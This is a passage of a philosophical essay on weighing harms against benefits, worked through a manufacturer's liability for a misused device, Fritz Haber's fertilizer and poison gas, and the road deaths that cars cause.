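If selling a product that some buyers will use to kill were enough to make the manufacturer responsible for the murders, no one could sell knives or rope on a large scale. What the manufacturer designed the product to do also matters. If it adds a setting that is useful only for injuring people, the injuries become part of its plan, or at least part of how it markets the product, and the doctrine of double effect then counts against it as well. Fritz Haber's relation to the gas attacks he directed was quite different from his relation to fertilizer.

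A manufacturer's responsibility also depends on the safeguards available. Suppose a lock costing $2 per owner each year would prevent half of the murders, saving 50 lives for $20 million, or $400,000 per life. An owner's free choice is a poor excuse for leaving out such a lock, since the manufacturer knew some owners would choose to kill and could have cheaply stopped many of them. The excuse is much better if the only effective safeguard would make the device useless to everyone.

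Finally, a manufacturer may still control the product after selling it. In a case that Jason Hanna discusses, someone poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it in the afternoon. Staying silent is worse than ordinary letting die, though it is not a second poisoning. Hanna thinks the poisoner should give the warning even if they could save five strangers from drowning instead. But the poisoner may not drive over an innocent person to deliver it, even if five people are about to drink. By analogy, a manufacturer that discovers a fatal fault should pay for a recall that saves 20 customers, even if the same money given to charity would save 100 strangers. An aggregationist would give the money to charity, unless neglecting recalls did more damage in the long run.

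Control may also turn an omission into something closer to an act. Quinn imagined a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it run on because it is taking him where he wants to go. He thought the passenger kills that person, because the train is serving his purpose. A manufacturer that can switch off a stolen device remotely, but leaves it running for the subscription fee, is in a similar position. Chatbot makers often run their products on their own computers, so they keep more control of this kind than knife makers do.

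Woollard warns against applying conclusions about human agents directly to machines. She argues that for driverless cars, what counts as doing harm will depend partly on conventions that nobody has yet settled, including what people expect of manufacturers and owners. The four facts above may also depend partly on such conventions. Without recognized rules about recalls or locks, it is hard to say how much a manufacturer has failed to do.

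### Failed, misused and withheld

Suppose the device could save 1,000 lives a year if it reached everyone who needed it, never failed and was never misused. In one world, faulty devices burst and kill 100 bystanders a year. In another, owners murder 100 bystanders a year with it. In a third, the manufacturer does not sell it in a remote region, where it would have saved 100 of the 1,000.

The net benefit is 900 lives in all three worlds. The benefit-harm ratio is also the same, at 10, if the analyst enters each of the 100 deaths as a harm. Neither score then distinguishes deaths caused by a burst device from murders or from deaths that an unsold device would have prevented. An analyst who instead treats the deaths in the unsold-device case as missing benefits has 900 lives saved and no harm to divide by.

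Barry and Øverland treat the duty to avoid enabling harm as stricter than the duty to avoid allowing it, but less strict than the duty to avoid causing it. They do not put numbers on this ordering, but as an illustration, a manufacturer might have to spend up to $10 million to avoid allowing a death, $20 million to avoid enabling one and $30 million to avoid causing one.

| How the 100 people die | Net benefit (lives) | The manufacturer's part | Required spending per death prevented |
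|---|---|---|---|
| The device fails | 900 | Causes the deaths | Up to $30 million |
| Owners misuse it | 900 | Enables the deaths | Up to $20 million |
| The manufacturer does not supply it | 900 | Allows the deaths | Up to $10 million |

If preventing all 100 deaths would cost $1.5 billion, or $15 million each, the manufacturer must fix the fault or fit the lock but need not supply the remote region. At $25 million each, it only has to fix the fault. An aggregationist who values a life at $10 million would require none of these measures at either price, but all of them at $9 million per life.

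The four facts can change these figures. A manufacturer that ships devices with a murderous setting and no lock may belong in the top row. The bottom row also assumes that the manufacturer owned the unsold devices. According to Matthew Hanser, preventing someone's rescue is worse than allowing harm when the resources the victim needs do not belong to you. On that view, seizing a charity's stock of the devices would be worse than declining to help. Drug regulators, who can keep other people's products from patients, are in a more difficult position than a company that declines to sell its own.

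### Somebody else would have built it

Makers of dangerous products often say that a competitor would have built them otherwise. If we judge by net benefit, this can be a complete defense. If a rival was ready to sell an identical device to the same people, the manufacturer's decision changed nothing. If the rival would have left out the guard that cuts the deaths from 100 to 60, the manufacturer has saved 40 lives a year by entering the market first.

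Howard-Snyder's examples show why this defense sounds unconvincing. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz is still the torturer, and Hans's willingness to do the same does not make Franz less guilty. In another of her cases, an assassin shoots his victim while a second assassin waits across the street in case he hesitates. The victim would have died anyway, but the first assassin still killed him. MacAskill and Mogensen's arms dealer likewise knows that a less scrupulous competitor will make the sale if the dealer refuses.

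Franz and the assassin also intend the deaths, which a manufacturer normally does not. An argument that fails for them might therefore work better for a company selling a useful product with some bad side effects. The forum essay *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* gives a more innocent example. You cut off another driver in traffic, not knowing that he is on his way to rob a bank, and he robs it a few minutes later than planned. You have slightly changed the robbery, but you have not harmed the victims.

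You differ from the arms dealer because you gave the robber nothing he could use. A manufacturer gives its customers the device, so it is closer to the dealer. A competitor's readiness to supply it may reduce what the manufacturer could have achieved by refusing, but the manufacturer is still the supplier. If that readiness were an excuse, two companies could each use the other as an excuse, and nobody would be responsible for supplying the device to the murderers.

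The factual claim is often doubtful too. If the rival would have needed two more years, at 100 deaths a year the manufacturer's decision led to 200 additional deaths, along with two additional years of benefits. The defense is most convincing when the rival is certain to sell something worse and the manufacturer uses its lead to make the product safer. Even then, it supports selling the device only with the guard.

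### Does everything we do cause harm?

MacAskill and Mogensen present a more general challenge. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which sperm fertilizes the egg, and so who is born. They estimate that if an action shifts the timing of 700,000 days in people's lives, it has probably changed at least one conception. The new person will affect others, and over the centuries some people will die in accidents that would not have happened if you had stayed home. As far as you can tell, about as many will escape accidents that would have killed them.

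Someone who accepts the harm-benefit asymmetry can't let these unknown deaths and rescues cancel out, as an aggregationist can. Suppose an ordinary act will lead to 1,000 distant deaths and 1,000 distant rescues, and that a death you cause counts twice as much as a life you save. The act scores 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. If you sit still, people will also die and escape death in the future, but you will only have allowed this, so the score is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. The benefit of an everyday errand, such as buying groceries, is too small to make up the difference. This implies that you should do as little as possible, which MacAskill and Mogensen regard as absurd and take as a reason to doubt the asymmetries.

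Effects can count even when nobody can foresee them. If you could ignore some small probability of killing one person, you could hardly ignore the same probability of killing a million. You can also kill someone through a long and obscure causal chain. If you press the button on a magician's sealed box, knowing that this will leave a person in the front row dead, you have killed that person, even if the box contains millions of unknown mechanisms.

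Another reply appeals to double effect, since shoppers do not intend any of the distant deaths. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* presents this reply as promising, but only for people willing to give up any stronger asymmetry, including the one that forbids driving over one person to reach five. The post also suggests that people's judgments may depend mostly on how vivid a harm is. If so, a constraint that covers the person on the path but not a stranger in a distant century may have no principled basis.

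The forum essay questions the size of the asymmetry. Perhaps most lives contain far more good than harm, so ordinary acts score above zero even with a heavy penalty for harm. If the distant benefits were three times the harms, the act above would score 3,000 − 2,000 = 1,000. Acting then need not be wrong on balance, but it still scores lower than inaction, which would score 3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000 if the same benefits and harms occurred anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that there is no greater reason to bring about a benefit yourself than to let it happen, so the act gets no extra points for causing the benefits.

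Their own solution is to try to improve the distant future directly, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected good could then be large enough to justify acting, but only for people who devote their whole lives to it. The forum essay argues that this would not work even for those people, because whatever makes a long human future more likely also makes a long and terrible one more likely, and a strong asymmetry gives the terrible possibilities extra weight.

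Unruh's reply is more convincing. She compares placing a rock on the rail of a highway bridge with swapping a rock already there for one just as likely to fall. The swap may change who gets hit, but it does not raise anyone's risk beforehand. Driving to the supermarket is like swapping the rocks. For any particular person two centuries from now, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one, so the constraint against doing harm gives no reason to stay home.

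MacAskill and Mogensen had anticipated this kind of argument and answered it with a case from Kamm. A town could buy an ambulance whose on-board AI prevents it from stopping for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients inside. Everyone in the town might be safer overall, but MacAskill and Mogensen think buying the ambulance would still be wrong. A defender of Unruh can reply that the ambulance raises one particular risk, being run over by an ambulance, in exchange for lowering another, whereas the supermarket trip raises no particular risk for anyone.

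Unruh rightly limits her reply to remote and unpredictable harms. If it covered every act that leaves people's risks unchanged, it would excuse the arms dealer whose competitor was certain to make the sale. The reply also doesn't excuse the manufacturer in version two of the device, because the bystanders faced no risk from the device until it went on sale, and the manufacturer can use its own records to estimate the risk each of them now faces.

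## What belongs on one balance sheet? Fertilizer and chemical weapons

The device is one product, so its benefits and the deaths it causes plainly belong in the same account. The accounting is harder when one person is behind both a great good and a great harm, as Fritz Haber was with synthetic fertilizer and poison gas. Farmers now use fertilizer made from ammonia produced by his process to grow food for roughly half of humanity, and armies have used explosives made from the same ammonia for more than a century. Asking whether the food makes up for the gas, as people often do, assumes that the good done by one invention can offset the harm done by another.

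### Ammonia, explosives and gas

Crops need nitrogen, but most plants cannot take it from the air. Farmers once relied on manure, on legumes such as peas, and on imported deposits such as Chilean saltpeter. Haber first tried to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen in 1904 and failed. He succeeded in 1908, with money from the chemical company BASF and help from his assistant Robert Le Rossignol. The reaction needed a temperature of about 550°C, at least 200 times atmospheric pressure, and osmium as a catalyst (Gal, 2015, *Remembering Fritz Haber in the year 2015*). Osmium was impractical for industry, so Carl Bosch of BASF had to find another catalyst. He also had to design equipment that could withstand the heat and pressure. The first plant using the Haber-Bosch process opened in 1913.

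A year later the British naval blockade cut off the saltpeter Germany needed for explosives and fertilizer. German reserves would have lasted a year at most, but BASF worked out how to turn ammonia into nitric acid on an industrial scale, and Germany was able to fight for more than four years. Gal thinks Haber bears no responsibility for this, because he made his discovery well before the war and did not control what others did with the ammonia. But Erisman and colleagues (2008) write in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* that Haber also wanted to supply raw material for explosives, although he spoke only of food in his Nobel lecture.

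Haber's role in gas warfare is not in doubt. He proposed using chlorine, built up the program and supervised the first large attack, near Ypres in Belgium on April 22, 1915. German troops released about 170 tons of chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the opposing trenches. According to Gal, the attack killed about 800 to 1,400 people, most of them French colonial soldiers. The British released chlorine that September, and the two sides eventually used about 50 substances. Haber's institute grew from fewer than 20 employees in 1914 to nearly 2,000 in 1918, according to *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research* (Schummer, 2018).

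Accounts of Haber's life often include the pesticide Zyklon B, which has a separate history. In 1917 Haber began a pest-control program, and by 1924 a company that grew out of it had developed Zyklon B, which contained cyanide and a pungent additive to warn anyone exposed. From 1941, seven years after Haber's death, the SS used it without the additive to murder more than a million people in the gas chambers, including some of his relatives. Gal considers it unjust to blame Haber for this, since nobody in the early 1920s could have suspected it, but thinks that gas warfare in the First World War influenced the Nazis' choice of method.

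### How many people does the process feed?

Erisman and colleagues estimated that synthetic nitrogen fed 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48% in 2008. They assumed that without it, other improvements would have raised farm productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000, and they counted the people this smaller harvest could not have fed as supported by fertilizer. They attributed about 4 billion births to fertilizer, or 42% of all births since 1908.

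The newest series, Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026), is less independent than it looks because it keeps the 48% share constant after 2008 and multiplies it by population. This gives about 3.9 billion people in 2023. The series cites a separate estimate by Rosa and Gabrielli, 3.8 billion for 2019, as support.

Other baselines give very different numbers. Smil (2002), in *Nitrogen and Food Production*, estimated that older farming methods applied to all of today's cropland could feed 2.9 to 3.2 billion people. Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui (2023), in *Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity*, modeled present-day farmland without synthetic nitrogen and found that it could feed about 3 to 14 billion people, depending mainly on how much of the harvest goes to animals and how much nitrogen farmers waste. The table compares these baselines with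 a current population of about 8.3 billion.

| Baseline without synthetic nitrogen | People farmers could feed | People who depend on it today |
|---|---|---|
| Older methods on today's cropland (Smil) | 2.9–3.2 billion | 5.1–5.4 billion |
| Modest progress without added nitrogen (Erisman and colleagues' 48%) | 4.3 billion | 4.0 billion |
| Modern organic farming, no crops fed to animals, nitrogen wasted as now (Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui) | 7.4 billion | 0.9 billion |
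| The same, with far less waste | 13.9 billion | None |

Under Smil's baseline, nitrogen gets credit for gains that came partly from better seeds, irrigation and machinery, so the first row is probably too high. The last two rows describe a reorganized food system that nobody has built. They are relevant to whether the world could stop using synthetic nitrogen, but much less to whether it could have done without it in the past. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) argues that there was no good substitute. In western Europe in the late nineteenth century, legumes typically yielded less than half as much as staple cereals. Manure only recycles nitrogen, and much of the nitrogen in today's plentiful manure came from synthetic fertilizer.

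Researchers also disagree about how much food the world could produce in future without synthetic nitrogen. *Global option space for organic agriculture is delimited by nitrogen availability*, by Barbieri, Pellerin and colleagues, found that a fully organic world would produce 36% less food. Morais (2021) also found a shortage of nitrogen, but thought further measures could make up for it. Resilience's *How nitrogen fertilizers changed the food system. Part 1* (2024) calls it an exaggeration to say that half the world would starve without synthetic nitrogen. That criticism is fair if the 48% is treated as a prediction, since diets and farming would change too.

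Feeding someone is also different from saving a life. Without the process, some of the 4 billion would have died early, but many would never have been born. Including the latter in the total assumes that creating a happy person is the same kind of benefit as saving one. Harsanyi's arguments do not help here, because they apply only to a fixed population. Counting only people who would have existed anyway gives a smaller and much less certain number, though probably still a large one. According to Smil, fertilizer mainly gives rich countries more meat and surplus food, but for at least a third of humanity it makes the difference between malnutrition and an adequate diet.

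### Counting the dead

Erisman and colleagues link explosives made from synthetic ammonia to 100–150 million deaths in twentieth-century wars. The figure comes from an online atlas of war deaths and includes people whom armies would have killed anyway. Armies had explosives before 1913, and the blockade did not stop the Allies from importing saltpeter. The estimate of people fed allows for the food farmers would have grown without the process, so comparing the two figures makes the process look worse than a consistent baseline would.

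Schummer counts about 9 million soldiers killed in the First World War over 1,567 days, an average of about 5,700 a day. At that rate, roughly 6.9 million of them would have lived if Germany had run out of nitrates after a year and surrendered. Even this estimate may be too high, because Germany could have turned to older, more expensive ways of getting nitrogen from the air.

Gal considers about 91,000 deaths and 1.2 million injuries from gas realistic. Schummer reports an estimate of 300,000 deaths and about a million injuries, and explains why any such figure is doubtful. Many shells contained both explosive and poison, so it was often unclear which had killed a soldier. Phosgene could take days to kill, and mustard gas could cause fatal cancers years later. Records are also poor for eastern and southern Europe and the Middle East, where few victims had protective equipment. Most of these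 problems would make the count too low.

None of these death tolls includes deaths from nitrogen pollution. Farmers apply about 115 million tons of synthetic nitrogen a year, according to *Self-fertilizing crops*, and about 65% of it escapes into water and air. It feeds algal blooms in rivers and coastal seas. Some becomes nitrous oxide, which warms the climate 265 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. *Genetic remodeling of soil diazotrophs enables partial replacement of synthetic nitrogen fertilizer* attributes nearly 2.5% of global greenhouse gas emissions to making, transporting and using nitrogen fertilizer. Erisman and colleagues also list ozone and fine particles in the air among the harms, but do not estimate how many people die as a result. Relying on their figures therefore means counting pollution deaths as zero, which is certainly too low.

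### Three accounts

These reservations apply to the following ratios for ammonia, for gas, and for everything Haber did. The gas ratio includes no lives saved because Gal judges that gas neither shortened the war nor reduced the killing.

| Account | People supported | Deaths | Benefit-harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia, with farming and explosives | 4 billion | 100–150 million | 27–40 |
| Gas alone | None | 91,000–300,000 | 0 |
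| Haber's whole career | 4 billion | 100.1–150.3 million | 27–40 |

The first result is fairly robust, since net benefit would remain positive even if only 1 in 25 of the 4 billion people owed their lives to the process. But the gas deaths are too few to change the ratio for Haber's career, and the total for war deaths probably already includes them. Adding the million people murdered with Zyklon B lowers the bottom of the range only to 26. If Haber had killed ten times as many people with gas, the ratio would still be at least 26. On the whole-career account, someone who has helped to feed billions can commit almost any crime and still have a large net benefit.

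Aggregationists do not have to accept this, because they judge decisions, and Haber did not have to choose between doing everything he did and doing nothing. Let *F* be the benefit of the food, *E* the harm from explosives, *B* any benefit of the gas and *H* its harm. In 1915 the choice was between *F* − *E* + *B* − *H* with gas and *F* − *E* without it. The difference is

(*F* − *E* + *B* − *H*) − (*F* − *E*) = *B* − *H*.

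Farmers would have had just as much fertilizer if nobody had opened the gas cylinders at Ypres, so the food cancels out of the comparison. The same marginal comparison decides whether the device should have a guard, and it gives a test of separability. If someone could have left out the harm and kept the benefit, the benefit does not justify the harm.

Schummer describes a technical link between fertilizer and chemical weapons, writing that chlorine was a by-product of making the hydrogen for ammonia synthesis. This is doubtful, since BASF made its hydrogen mainly from coke and steam. But even if the plants had produced chlorine as waste, that would not have required anyone to use it as a weapon.

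### Haber's defense of gas

If the food cannot justify the gas, its use needs a separate justification. Haber believed that gas would save lives by shortening the war. The arithmetic is less absurd than one might expect. At 5,700 deaths a day, gas would have had to shorten the war by about 16 days to make up for 91,000 deaths, or 52 days to make up for 300,000. Ending the war at Ypres would have spared about 7.5 million soldiers, so by this reckoning a 4% chance of immediate peace would have made up for 300,000 deaths.

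The attack at Ypres opened a gap of 6 to 8 kilometers in the front, but the German army had too few troops nearby to exploit it. The Allies soon had masks and gas of their own. According to Schummer, Haber was fully aware that his program would start an arms race, so his prediction of a quick victory is hard to defend even on what he knew at the time.

After the war, Haber and other chemists also argued that gas was more humane than other weapons because it killed a smaller share of its victims. About 7% of gas casualties died on Gal's figures, compared with about 30% of all military casualties on Schummer's. Schummer's higher estimate of gas deaths would raise the 7% to 23%. But this argument would hold only if armies had used gas instead of shells, and they used both. German chemists developed irritant powders that passed through gas masks, so that soldiers would tear off their masks and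 breathe the phosgene fired at the same time. Many gas survivors also suffered from blindness, lung disease or other effects for the rest of their lives.

Schummer's main objection is that Haber's defense considers only one war. A general deciding whether to use gas can judge that attack by its likely outcome. But a chemist who develops a new weapon makes it available to every later government or terrorist group that learns how to make it, and others build on the research, so a utilitarian must count those consequences too. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s, with tens of thousands of casualties. Schummer concludes that developing a weapon is wrong even if one use of it prevents more harm than it causes, because the later harms are foreseeable and will outweigh that benefit.

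The distinction is sound, and it greatly weakens the argument about 16 days. Schummer's conclusion is more debatable. A utilitarian should count only the later attacks that would not have happened without the research, and several other German chemists had also proposed chemical weapons. Schummer replies that this no more excuses the researcher than a willing colleague excused the SS torturer, but a utilitarian is asking how much difference the research made. A general ban on weapons research could also leave the most powerful new weapons to governments that ignore the ban. Schummer says that people need not be pacifists to accept his conclusion, but those who think a country may defend itself will want to know what it should do when its enemy keeps developing new weapons.

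### What the other positions imply

A contractualist would ask what could justify the attack to a soldier standing downwind. The food grown with fertilizer can't justify it, because he would have had that food without the attack. The prospect of a shorter war might have made the attack a good bet for him in advance, but Frick's decomposition test requires the troops who open the gas cylinders to justify doing so to the men in the opposite trench, whom they are about to poison.

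Ammonia is easier to defend on this view. A person who would otherwise starve has as strong a claim as a soldier who will die from an explosive, so contractualists who consider numbers when harms are comparable can favor the larger group. But people who exist only because of the process would have had no complaint if nobody had invented it. A contractualist therefore has to leave many of the 4 billion out of the comparison and defend ammonia by its benefit to those who would have gone hungry without it.

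Rights theorists and supporters of double effect condemn the gas more directly. Haber intended it to poison soldiers or drive them from their trenches, so the harm was his means. On these views, a net benefit cannot justify killing someone who still has the right not to be killed. But gunners also intend to kill, so this reasoning also condemns ordinary artillery unless soldiers in a war lose some of their rights against the enemy. If they do, there must be some other reason to object to gas in particular. One possible reason is that the main powers had promised not to use it. The Hague Convention of 1907 prohibited poison and poisoned weapons, with no exception for retaliation. Another possible reason is that gas drifts and lingers, so nobody can aim it reliably at soldiers alone.

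Another reason to keep the accounts separate is that causing harm differs from enabling it. Haber helped carry out the gas attacks himself. He supplied a means of making explosives, but others used them, and he had no reason to expect what the SS would do with Zyklon B. The whole-career account adds these deaths together as if he had played the same part in all of them.

Even in judging Haber as a person, Schummer rejects the idea that scientific achievements can outweigh moral failure. He considers the Fritz Haber Institute in Berlin, whose name, he argues, honors Haber's whole life and holds it up as a model to young scientists. The same reasoning, he objects, could honor Nazi physiologists who gained useful knowledge from lethal experiments on prisoners. The comparison is imperfect, because the physiologists' research depended on their crimes and Haber's work on ammonia did not depend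 on his. But this difference also supports keeping the accounts separate, since one can praise the discovery of ammonia synthesis without treating it as offsetting gas warfare.

Haber would have rejected part of this criticism. The Davidson Institute quotes his view that a scientist belongs to the world in peacetime but "during wartime he belongs to his country". Schummer argues that morality requires impartiality, so loyalty to one nation cannot create a moral duty to develop such weapons. In cost-benefit terms, Haber was deciding who had standing, meaning whose gains and losses count. Leaving out the enemy's dead makes gas look better, at least until the enemy can also use it on soldiers whose deaths are counted.

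### Banning a use and keeping the chemical

International law now separates the good uses of chemicals from the bad ones much as the separability test does. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, prohibits states from using, developing, stockpiling or transferring chemical weapons, and required them to destroy the weapons they had. Inspectors from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check compliance. Companies may still produce and sell chlorine, which industry needs to make many civilian products, but the treaty forbids anyone to use it as a weapon. The treaty lists the most dangerous chemicals in three classes, based on their toxicity and their usefulness for other purposes, and each class has different reporting requirements.

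Earlier law had tried to ban particular methods. The Hague agreement of 1899 banned projectiles designed to spread harmful gases, but the German army released its chlorine at Ypres from cylinders. Schummer thinks this broke the broader agreement of 1907 but not the one of 1899. A rule based on purpose is harder to evade by switching methods, but also harder to enforce when the chemical is widely used. Attackers in Syria's civil war used chlorine as well as sarin and mustard gas.

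Schummer mainly objects that the convention allows research. States may keep up to one metric ton of poisons such as the nerve agent VX for medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, an amount he calculates could in theory kill almost a billion people. In 2015, eighty countries declared facilities or small-scale production under these rules. Supporters of the exemption can argue that designing masks or antidotes requires some of the poison. Schummer replies that attackers need masks too. Assault troops in the trenches wore them to advance through their own gas. So defensive research only partly passes the separability test, because some protections also help attackers.

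### Could the good have come without the harm?

Explosives are harder to separate from fertilizer than gas is. Ammonium nitrate is both a fertilizer and an explosive, and anyone who can make ammonia cheaply has the main ingredient for both uses. In 1908 Haber could not have published a method that worked only for farmers. The decision to develop the process should therefore be judged by weighing the food against at least some of the war deaths. But governments could buy fertilizer without going to war, so a general could not cite the harvest to justify a bombardment, even though the same deaths can be weighed against the food when judging Haber.

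Fertilizer's pollution is partly separable from its benefits. The share of applied nitrogen that cereals took up fell from about 80% in 1960 to about 30% in 2000, according to Erisman and colleagues. Some loss is unavoidable, but a farmer who could use less fertilizer without reducing the harvest cannot justify the excess by pointing to the people the harvest feeds.

The whole-career account also raises the question of how much of the food the world owes to Haber himself. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had tried to make ammonia from its elements some years before him, and someone else would probably have succeeded eventually. If a rival had opened the first plant in 1923 instead of 1913, the world would have lost little food, because by 1918 most of the ammonia from Haber's process had gone into explosives. Germany, however, might have run short of nitrates in 1915. On that assumption,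 most of the 4 billion people would have been fed anyway, and Haber mainly prolonged the war by being first.

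## Can small shared risks justify certain deaths? Automobiles

Growing wheat with Haber's fertilizer didn't require poison gas, so the food it produced could not excuse the gas. Road deaths are harder to separate from the benefits of cars, because the same driving that gets people to work also causes the deaths. At current American rates, a ten-mile drive leads to a death about once in nine million trips, and hardly anyone thinks it wrong to take one. But Americans drive so much that tens of thousands of people are certain to die each year. The dispute is about whether deaths that are certain in total become acceptable because each person's risk is small and widely shared.

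### Counting the dead

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025 (World Health Organization [WHO], *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed*, 2026). More than half of the dead were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. For 2021, WHO's *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue* (2023) put pedestrians at 23% of deaths (274,000 people) and cyclists at 6% (71,000). A study by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated a higher total of 1.34 million deaths in 2023, almost a third of them pedestrians (reported in Cullinan, *World Commits to Cut Traffic Deaths*, 2026).

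In a world of about 8.2 billion people, 1.16 million deaths a year means a yearly risk of about 1 in 7,000 for the average person. Over seventy years at the same rate, the risk is about 1 in 100. So whether the risk is small depends on whether one considers a trip, a year or a lifetime.

Crashes are only part of the harm. In *Car harm*, Miner, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate that cars and the system built around them have killed 60 to 80 million people since cars were invented, about as many as died in the two world wars, and now cause 1 in 34 deaths.

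| Cause | Deaths in 2019 | Deaths since the car's invention |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1.30 million | 54–69 million |
| Air pollution from traffic | 0.25 million | 6.3–9 million |
| Lead from fuel, batteries and paint | 0.12 million | 0.9–5.7 million |
| Total | 1.67 million | 61–83 million |

The crash figures cover all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, buses and trucks, so they are too high for cars alone. But the totals leave out deaths from noise, lack of exercise and deliberate attacks, and Miner and colleagues consider them conservative. They chose not to weigh the harms against the benefits, because they think research and policy have given the harms too little priority. Their total therefore isn't compared with the deaths that would have happened without motor vehicles. Horses and trains also kill people, so some of the 60 to 80 million would have died in other kinds of traffic.

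Part of this harm could have been avoided without losing the benefits. From 1923 to 2021, refiners added lead to gasoline to improve engine performance. Cars can run without leaded gasoline, so the usefulness of driving does not justify the deaths caused by the lead.

### Safer miles, more deaths

Long-run American records show how much the choice between a harm count and a harm rate matters. The first two rows below come from the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), and the last from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). The final column divides deaths by the country's population.

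| Year | Deaths | Miles driven | Deaths per 100 million miles | Yearly risk per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 12,155 | 48 billion | 25.54 | 1 in 8,700 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1.26 trillion | 4.41 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 3.33 trillion | 1.10 | 1 in 9,300 |

Between 1920 and 1972, traffic deaths per mile fell by 83%, but Americans drove 26 times as far, so the number of deaths more than quadrupled. This was a great success or a disaster, depending on whether one judges by the rate or the number of deaths. Contractualists instead need to know the risk to each person, which more than doubled.

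By 2025 a mile of driving was 23 times safer than in 1920, but the average resident's yearly risk was almost the same because people travelled so much further. An aggregationist has no objection if the benefits of the extra miles outweighed the deaths they caused. People who don't drive have more reason to object, since they share the risk but get little of the extra travel.

The global figures have the same ambiguity. WHO's headline figure, a 21% fall between 2011 and 2025, is for deaths per person. The number of deaths fell by only 9%, as the road-safety charity iRAP notes in *WHO new data*.

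### What is a mile worth?

Estimates of the benefits are much poorer than estimates of the harms. Miner and colleagues mention that cars connect isolated towns, carry people with disabilities and give their owners privacy, but they do not quantify these benefits. Economists can infer a value from what people pay to drive or from the time they save, but they observe these choices in places already built around cars. As Miner and colleagues point out, cars allowed homes, jobs and shops to spread so far apart that driving became the most convenient way to reach them. Some of the time a car saves its owner today therefore only makes up for the longer distances that cars created. The benefit of cars is smaller when compared with a country built around trains and buses, but nobody knows how much smaller.

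The benefit needed to outweigh the deaths is easier to calculate. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles cost about 16 cents a mile. If a car saves 20 minutes on a ten-mile trip and the driver values time at $20 an hour, the time saved is worth 67 cents a mile. Many trips would still have a net benefit after subtracting the cost of the car and fuel, although injuries and pollution raise the benefit required. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) estimates that crashes cost most countries 3% of their gross domestic product, including medical treatment and lost work.

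The average mile driven may do more good than harm even if driving at the current speed, rather than slightly slower, does not. Norcross used speed limits to argue that most people already trade lives for convenience, and this trade can be roughly estimated. According to WHO, each 1% increase in average speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4%. If this also works in reverse, driving 1% slower would save about 1,470 American lives a year, valued at $21 billion. At an average speed of 35 miles per hour, it would also add about 960 million hours of driving. With one person in each vehicle and time valued at $20 an hour, the delay would cost $19 billion, so an aggregationist should favor driving more slowly. With an average of 1.5 people per vehicle, it would cost $29 billion, and the aggregationist should accept the 1,470 deaths. Some of the people saved by slower driving would be pedestrians,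 although only people in vehicles would lose time.

### How much risk do people accept?

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer such questions by looking at what people already tolerated. He assumed that a society finds, by trial and error, a nearly optimal balance between a technology's risks and benefits, so the risks it has come to accept are a guide to which risks are acceptable. He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities mainly by what participants spent on them, and the benefit of involuntary ones by what they added to people's incomes. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate about eight times the risk for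 twice the benefit.

Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks fits cars badly. Drivers choose the risks of the road in a way that pedestrians do not choose the risk of being hit. Taken literally, Starr's factor of 1,000 would make a risk that is just acceptable for drivers far too high for pedestrians on the same street. The driver's choice may also be limited, since many commuters have no bus to take.

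Researchers can also ask people what risks they would accept, as Otway and Cohen mention in *Revealed Preferences* (1975), their comments on Starr. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues did this in 1978, asking members of a civic organization in Oregon and their spouses to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought many of the current risks were too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. They would tolerate more risk from activities that were voluntary or that they considered more beneficial. Their tolerance also depended on whether a risk was familiar and whether the people exposed could control it.

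Fischhoff and colleagues also objected to the method itself. People may live with a risk because nobody has told them about it or because they cannot buy a safer product. Treating their behavior as approval then makes existing arrangements a standard of what is right. Totals also don't show whether the same people bear the risks and receive the benefits.

The history of the car supports this criticism. *Death and the Car* (Culver, 2018) reports that cars killed more than 200,000 Americans during the 1920s, most of them pedestrians and about half of them children. Many city residents saw the car as an intruder. Traffic engineers, insurers and car makers then helped change public opinion by promoting the idea that streets were for fast traffic, and the new offense of jaywalking shifted blame to the people cars hit. If the people who profit from a risk helped persuade the public to accept it,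 that acceptance is weak evidence that the risk is worth taking.

### Calabresi's gift

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi put the problem to his students as a thought experiment. In a passage from his 1985 book that appears in Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010), an evil deity offers society any gift it likes, as long as the gift does not save lives. In return the deity will choose 1,000 young men and women at random each year, and they will die horribly. Almost all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the automobile, which he said took some 55,000 lives a year. (That was the American figure for the early 1970s. By 1985 it was 43,825, still about 44 times the deity's price.)

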